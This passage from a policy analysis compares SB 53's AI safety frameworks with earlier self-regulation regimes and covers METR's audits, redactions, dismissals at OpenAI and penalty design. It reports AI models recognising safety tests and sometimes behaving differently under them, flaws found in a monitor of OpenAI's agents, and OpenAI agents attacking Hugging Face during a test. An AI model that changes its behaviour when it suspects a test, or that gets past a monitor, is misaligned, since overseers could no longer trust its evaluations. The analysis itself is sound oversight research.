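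Anthropic's public sentence left out a doubt that the company had put in writing, although Anthropic can fairly say that the sentence matched its central estimate. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, and more public reporting under SB 53 would not have exposed it.

METR had also been critical in May, concluding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion on the same subject (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. Receiving free tokens and access evidently hasn't stopped METR from disagreeing in public, though it acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could lead to it losing access in future. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict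 reviewed the person's work.

### The redactions and the new terms

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

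Anthropic has given METR different terms for different jobs. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes did a lighter review using only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) later announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave up its right to block publication.

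| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anything, including the whole review; it removed nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews and the private risk report | Any non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |
| Team with employee-like access, announced October 2026 | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures |

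Under the new terms, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic might still have been able to remove the same evidence, depending on how broadly it defines the categories. "Model architectures" could cover some of the work on algorithms, but it is harder to see how it would cover a forecast.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. METR has similar day-to-day access, but Anthropic chose it, whereas banks don't choose their inspectors. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and the consulting firm Accenture.

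A bad result has no automatic consequence either. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

An outside evaluator needs the developer's employees to explain the data and point out what is missing. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. At OpenAI, a dispute over three dismissals has left it unclear how freely staff can talk to outside evaluators.

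On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The *Fortune* headline on Forlini's article, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), describes them as involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

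The three researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he checked with his managers, had support from board members and executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

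OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had accessed an executive's e-mail, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). She answered that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and denied that OpenAI had dismissed them for raising concerns. The company did not answer directly when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

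The published evidence isn't enough to decide who is right. A company can have good reasons to limit what staff tell even an evaluator it has invited, and OpenAI may hold evidence it can't publish. But OpenAI says the policies were clear, while the researchers wrote that policies during the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". OpenAI could help settle that disagreement, without revealing any secrets, by releasing dated copies of the rules.

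Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which conversations broke the rules will probably say less to evaluators. SB 53 does little to reassure them, because its whistleblower chapter does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom staff may safely report. Both sides say they want OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company.

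### Compulsory checks

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to undergo an independent audit every year. California's legislature had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53. Under the Illinois law, these developers will no longer be able to avoid an outside check by not inviting anyone to do one.

How well the audits work will depend heavily on who hires the auditors. If AI developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have the same reason to be lenient that organic certifiers have. Illinois could avoid this by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors will also need to see at least as much as METR did, including private versions of public reports. A critical audit will change little unless the state acts on it or the developer expects the state to act.

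Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and reported that none was law on 4 December. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so the other two are more relevant here.

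The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would choose them, so a developer could not replace a strict evaluator with an easier one. Even if developers had to fund the evaluators through a levy, they would not negotiate fees with them. The evaluators could also examine models that only a company's staff use, which SB 53 largely keeps out of public reports. If they found a serious danger, the regulator could block the model. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

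Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This check has the clearest consequence for failure, because the developer could not release the model. Officials would decide, so the developer could not choose its checker, but the officials would need to run or repeat tests themselves. When car regulators approved Volkswagen's diesels, they relied mostly on the company's own results. Approval before release also comes too late to prevent harm during development, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

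The White House has preferred lighter measures. In March 2026, according to Gallagher, it recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks or independent verification at the federal level. By October, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators but can still choose which ones.

### Audit standards and licensed regulators

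Auditors need to agree on what an audit involves. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, is working on this. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI can't make developers open their files, and it can't punish those that fail an audit. Its levels would mainly help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, which is difficult when both conclude that the company passed.

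Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk. Private regulators, licensed and supervised by the government, would compete to find the best technical methods for achieving them. Every developer would have to choose one of these regulators and pay for its services. To guard against leniency, the government could revoke a lax regulator's licence.

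That works if the government can tell which regulators are lax. For car exhaust, it could measure emissions on the road and compare the results. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless regulator and a careful one might both go ten years without one. The government would then have to judge regulators by their methods, which is the technical work it had hoped to leave to them. Near misses such as the Hugging Face break-in could provide some evidence, but only if developers had to report them.

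### Objections to compulsory checks

A shortage of auditors was a strong argument for delaying CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme, which by some estimates needed thousands of assessors. The argument is weaker for frontier AI because there are so few companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of one person working full-time for about 27 weeks. If each of the ten subjects in an SB 53 framework took as much work, at each of the 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, annual audits would need roughly 60 to 70 people rather than thousands, though some subjects would be harder than others. It may be harder to find people who understand frontier models and aren't hoping to work for a developer, as the job offer to a member of METR's team suggests.

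Speed could be a harder problem than numbers. If Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, an auditor who visits every year will find twice as many changes each time as before.

Anthropic's explanation for its redactions is plausible. Details of how it speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which might make AI development more dangerous. The details would also be commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. Both are reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't explain why a regulator with a duty of confidentiality shouldn't see it. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks members should ask for METR's full report. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's reasoning without making anything public.

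Gallagher's objection that a company can pass an audit by writing an easy framework applies to any audit that checks only compliance. METR went further, asking in May whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion and in November whether the public report fairly represented the private one. An auditor can ask both questions even when the framework is weak. But an auditor with a narrow legal duty might never ask them, so much will depend on how Illinois defines the audit.

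Dean Ball's argument against writing technical standards into law is strongest when applied to the tests themselves. Anthropic changed its research threshold within the past year, and OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. If a legislature had written either into law, it would probably have had to amend that law already. Licensed regulators could revise their methods faster, as Hadfield and Clark intend, but the government would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

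Many useful checks don't need a technical standard. An auditor with access to OpenAI's files could find out whether the company ever assigned GPT-6 Astra a loss-of-control tier, even if nobody agreed on where to set the tiers.

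## Which weaknesses AI frameworks share with the earlier regimes

SB 53 shares several weaknesses with the seven earlier regimes. It also has a weakness that none of them had, because it lets developers rewrite the standard they have to meet.

| Regime | Who writes the standard? | Who measures compliance? | Who checks the measurement? | What does a false declaration cost? | Whom does the promise bind? |
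|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | US Commerce Department, with EU approval | The company | The company or an assessor it chose | Usually no fine for a first offence | The company, but not US intelligence agencies |
| Privacy Shield and its successor | The same authorities | The company | As before, with more government checks of documents | An FTC order, with fines for breaking it | The company; a separate presidential order has limited the agencies since 2022 |
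| Organic labels | Congress and USDA | The farm, through its records | A certifier the farm chooses and pays | Loss of the certificate; prison for fraud | Certified businesses, which did not include many brokers until 2024 |
| Diesel cars | Legislators and regulators | The manufacturer or a testing service it paid | Regulators, who rarely tested on the road before 2015 | More than €32 billion for Volkswagen | The manufacturer |
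| Factory pollution reports | EPA or a state agency | The factory | Officials occasionally; citizens can read the reports | Up to two years in prison | The permit holder |
| Defence contractors | The US standards agency | The contractor | Usually nobody before the contract | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | The contractor |
| Food ingredients | Congress and FDA | The company or experts it helped choose | FDA, if it learns of the ingredient | A warning letter or enforcement action | The company |
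| SB 53 | The developer, on ten subjects set by law | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer invites them | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer |

Safe Harbor failed because companies' promises did not restrain the US government. SB 53 has a similar gap. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a framework need not cover what federal agencies lawfully do with a model. The legislature also acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, but for now companies below the revenue threshold don't have to write a framework.

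### Standards the company writes and may rewrite

The earlier regimes only partly share the weakness of company-written standards, because a public authority set the standard in all seven. The food-ingredient rule comes closest to company-written standards, since each company decides whether its evidence meets the legal test. SB 53 gives developers more freedom. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

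This makes it harder for outsiders to compare companies. Connolly could check more than a thousand Safe Harbor members against the same privacy principle. Someone checking AI developers must first work out what each one promised, and two developers can both comply with their own frameworks while accepting very different levels of risk.

AI developers' power to rewrite their own standard is new. A Safe Harbor company could leave the scheme, but it couldn't edit the privacy principles. Union Oil could not excuse its pollution by pointing to heavy rain, because it had not followed the official procedure for adding that defence to its permit. An AI developer can change its framework without anyone's permission. It has 30 days to publish a material change, and the act does not expressly require it to publish the change before relying on it. A developer could perhaps drop a rule, release a model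 that the rule would have blocked, and publish the change a few weeks later. When it released the model, though, it would still have to publish a report describing how it had followed its framework, so the change might be hard to hide.

Developers can also use this power to strengthen their frameworks as they learn about new risks. But the act treats stricter and weaker rules the same way.

### Tests the company runs

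AI developers fully share this weakness with carmakers, factories and defence contractors. They also have more control over the test. A factory must sample its wastewater using a method the government specifies, whereas an AI developer generally chooses both the test and the method.

Volkswagen's cars passed because their software recognised the official test. AI models can often recognise tests too. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, explains how Anthropic looked for this. An investigator reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier Claude models.

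Some models write that they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which recorded such remarks in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one test. That figure counts only what the model wrote, while the 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 came from its internal states, so the two figures do not show a trend. Anthropic's comparison of four models by one method is better evidence that test recognition is increasing.

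It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots, including on hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 per cent of the others. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the models safer, because the most artificial scenarios may also have been the most obviously dangerous. In one episode, a model suspected a simulated test, considered that refusing might be the correct response, and still carried out the instruction.

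Other experiments have directly changed models' suspicion that they are being tested, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing reasoning about being tested altered how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. According to the critique of Anthropic's system card, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this suspicion affects Mythos 5.2, though readers would need one to judge the model's other safety results.

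Volkswagen built its software to deceive regulators, whereas none of this evidence suggests that AI developers built their models to cheat on safety tests. The models' ability to recognise a test seems to have grown as they became more capable in general. Its effect on behaviour also varies, while Volkswagen's software reliably switched the car into a dirtier mode on the road. A developer that publishes test results may be honest, but anyone relying on them has a similar problem to a regulator reading Volkswagen's figures, because the results may not describe what happens in ordinary use.

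SB 53 excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the statement was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that developers should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on the test setting. If a developer has published evidence that its model often recognises tests, a court might not consider an unqualified safety claim based on those tests reasonable.

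An outside auditor who ran the same kind of test would not solve the problem, since Volkswagen's cars also passed in a California government laboratory. Testers could instead make their tests harder to recognise, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models identify a given test. The equivalent of a road test would be to monitor models in real use, but that may become more difficult. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests models before release, says in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

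### Outside checks that depend on an invitation

AI frameworks partly share the earlier regimes' lack of outside checks. SB 53 requires none, but some AI developers have allowed deeper scrutiny than most Safe Harbor members received. METR, for example, interviewed Anthropic's staff and studied its internal data. The European Commission can now test models, and Illinois will require audits from 2028.

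Until then, an American developer can usually skip a voluntary check. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model Anthropic had released without giving it to the institute. SB 53 requires a developer to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, but the developer may report that none did.

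### The price of a breach

SB 53 also partly shares the weakness of low penalties for false statements. A Safe Harbor company usually paid nothing for its first false claim. An AI developer can pay up to $1 million, but that may still be much less than it gains from the false statement.

A company that thinks only about money will comply if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

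SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. A developer right at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $9.6 million a week. If it skipped a test that its framework requires, released a model a week early and gained a full week's revenue as a result, the maximum penalty would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. With a one-in-ten chance of paying, the expected penalty would be $100,000, or about 1 per cent of the gain. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year would take in about $192 million a week and face the same maximum penalty.

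This calculation counts the developer's revenue rather than its profit. If the developer keeps a tenth of its revenue as profit, its gain falls to $960,000, slightly less than the maximum penalty. It would then comply if the chance of paying the maximum was above 96 per cent. The true gain could be even smaller, because the company's older models would have kept earning money during that week. It could also be larger, if releasing a model before a competitor won customers who stayed for years.

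The attorney general might also prove several violations, for example if a developer skipped the test, falsely claimed to have run it and left it out of the required report. But it would take ten maximum penalties to exceed a gain of $9.6 million, and the act bases each penalty on how serious the violation is.

Other laws add to the cost, because SB 53 preserves existing legal remedies. In its suit against OpenAI, California wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to Xinhua. Such an order rises with the gain, but it deters less than it seems to. If a developer that gets caught loses both the gain and the penalty, it will comply when

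p × (F + G) > G

If a company gains $9.6 million by not complying and the penalty is $1 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. The company keeps the full gain if it isn't caught, and if it is, it ends up only $1 million worse off than if it had complied.

*California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists lost goodwill among AI users as another risk of breaking the law. That loss could cost a large developer far more than $1 million, especially if business customers left, but only if someone discovered the breach. Volkswagen had far more than $1 million to lose and cheated anyway, probably because it did not expect to get caught. Better detection might therefore deter violations more than a higher maximum penalty would.

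Lawmakers have tied penalties to a company's turnover or the cost of training a model. The EU can fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which is about eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30 per cent for a repeat offence. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first offence would have been at least $10 million. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's penalties as being for harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so they would not necessarily have applied to a skipped test.

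### Who supervises the developers

SB 53 mostly avoids the problem of a dependent supervisor. Only California's attorney general, who is elected, can sue for the penalty. The governor can't dismiss the attorney general over a lawsuit, whereas the president can now dismiss members of the FTC.

Only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53, so nobody else can step in if the attorney general decides not to. Environmental groups, by contrast, could sue a refinery even when officials did nothing. Incident reports under SB 53 go to Cal OES, which is part of the governor's administration. In the EU, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has to weigh safety against its other political and economic aims.

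California's attorney general is also short of information, because developers hold most of the evidence. An official with complete political independence would have the same difficulty.

### Remedies for people harmed

AI frameworks partly share Safe Harbor's lack of a remedy. Europeans whose data reached an American intelligence agency under Safe Harbor had no effective way to challenge that. Someone injured by an AI model may be able to sue under ordinary law, such as negligence, because SB 53 leaves those claims in place. But SB 53 itself gives the injured person no right to sue a developer for breaking its framework. It gives a right to sue only to certain employees who suffer retaliation.

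Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. The office must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public. Developers' reports are confidential, though a court might order a developer to hand over documents during a lawsuit.

A right to compensation is also worth little if the company can't pay. SB 53 covers incidents that could cause more than $1 billion of property damage, which is two years' revenue for the smallest company that must write a framework. Preventing harm on that scale therefore matters more than being able to sue afterwards.

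### No higher standard to enforce

Max Schrems could challenge Safe Harbor because EU law set a standard, adequate protection, that the scheme had to meet.

Someone who thinks SB 53 protects people too little has no comparable rule to rely on. The act sets no minimum level of safety. One of its opening findings is that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but the finding itself imposes no duty. American constitutional law generally doesn't require a state to protect people from private companies either. California could have passed a weaker law or none at all, just as Congress could let food companies judge their own ingredients.

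The European court annulled Safe Harbor because it protected people too little. A legal challenge to SB 53 would more likely come from a developer that objected to the duty to publish or relied on federal law, so an American court would probably be deciding whether SB 53 asks too much of companies. SB 53 could therefore last longer than Safe Harbor did, even if it is no better at detecting false declarations.

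The EU's Code of Practice does have a higher standard above it, the AI Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce those risks. Signing the Code is only one way to show that they are doing so. In principle, a provider could follow its own framework and still break the act. A claimant might also argue that the Commission had accepted a Code too weak to satisfy the act, which would resemble the argument against Safe Harbor.

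That argument would be harder to win because the act does not specify how much risk may remain, which gives judges a less definite standard than the requirement of "essentially equivalent" protection did. It would also be harder to bring to court. Schrems could start with the Irish regulator, but only the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so an individual has no national regulator to take to court in the same way.

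### Evidence from schemes that did not begin with a scandal

The seven regimes are a biased sample because all of them attracted lawsuits or official criticism. A scheme whose members kept their promises would have left fewer records to study. Two wider studies help correct for this by comparing many companies, whether or not anyone had accused them of wrongdoing.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered badly, particularly after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the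 association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

Responsible Care resembles an AI safety framework more closely than most of the seven regimes do, because each company decided how much to promise.

The researchers used factories' public reports of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations more slowly.

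The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies, so there is only weak evidence that the programme slowed its members' improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and members were improving too, but there is no sign that joining the programme was the reason.

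King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, whose own association had, by one scholar's account, greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The association had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could shut down a plant. The association twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete intensely, and SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model.

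SB 53 improves on Responsible Care in two ways. It applies to every large developer, so a careless company can't stay out or gain special credibility by joining. It also has penalties, but it lacks the "informed outsiders" who, the researchers suggested, may be needed to apply them.

The chemical industry later moved in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the programme now required security measures with third-party verification. King later summarised the research in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, saying that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance.

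*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, or if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep it. The paper concludes that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters companies from breaking the law.

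The finding about threats complicates the case for simply raising SB 53's penalties. A developer that writes a framework only because the law requires it may promise as little as possible, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept some of their more ambitious commitments in separate voluntary documents. The finding about close supervision points to a clearer weakness in SB 53, which doesn't provide for routine inspections. The study can't show how large the effect would be for AI developers, because inspectors know how to measure air pollution but have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk.

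For the same reason, nobody could yet run a study like King and Lenox's on AI developers. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because American factories had to publish their emissions, and they warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their own assessments, but each company can use different tests and thresholds. California's annual summary of incidents will be anonymous, so it won't show which developers' frameworks are working.
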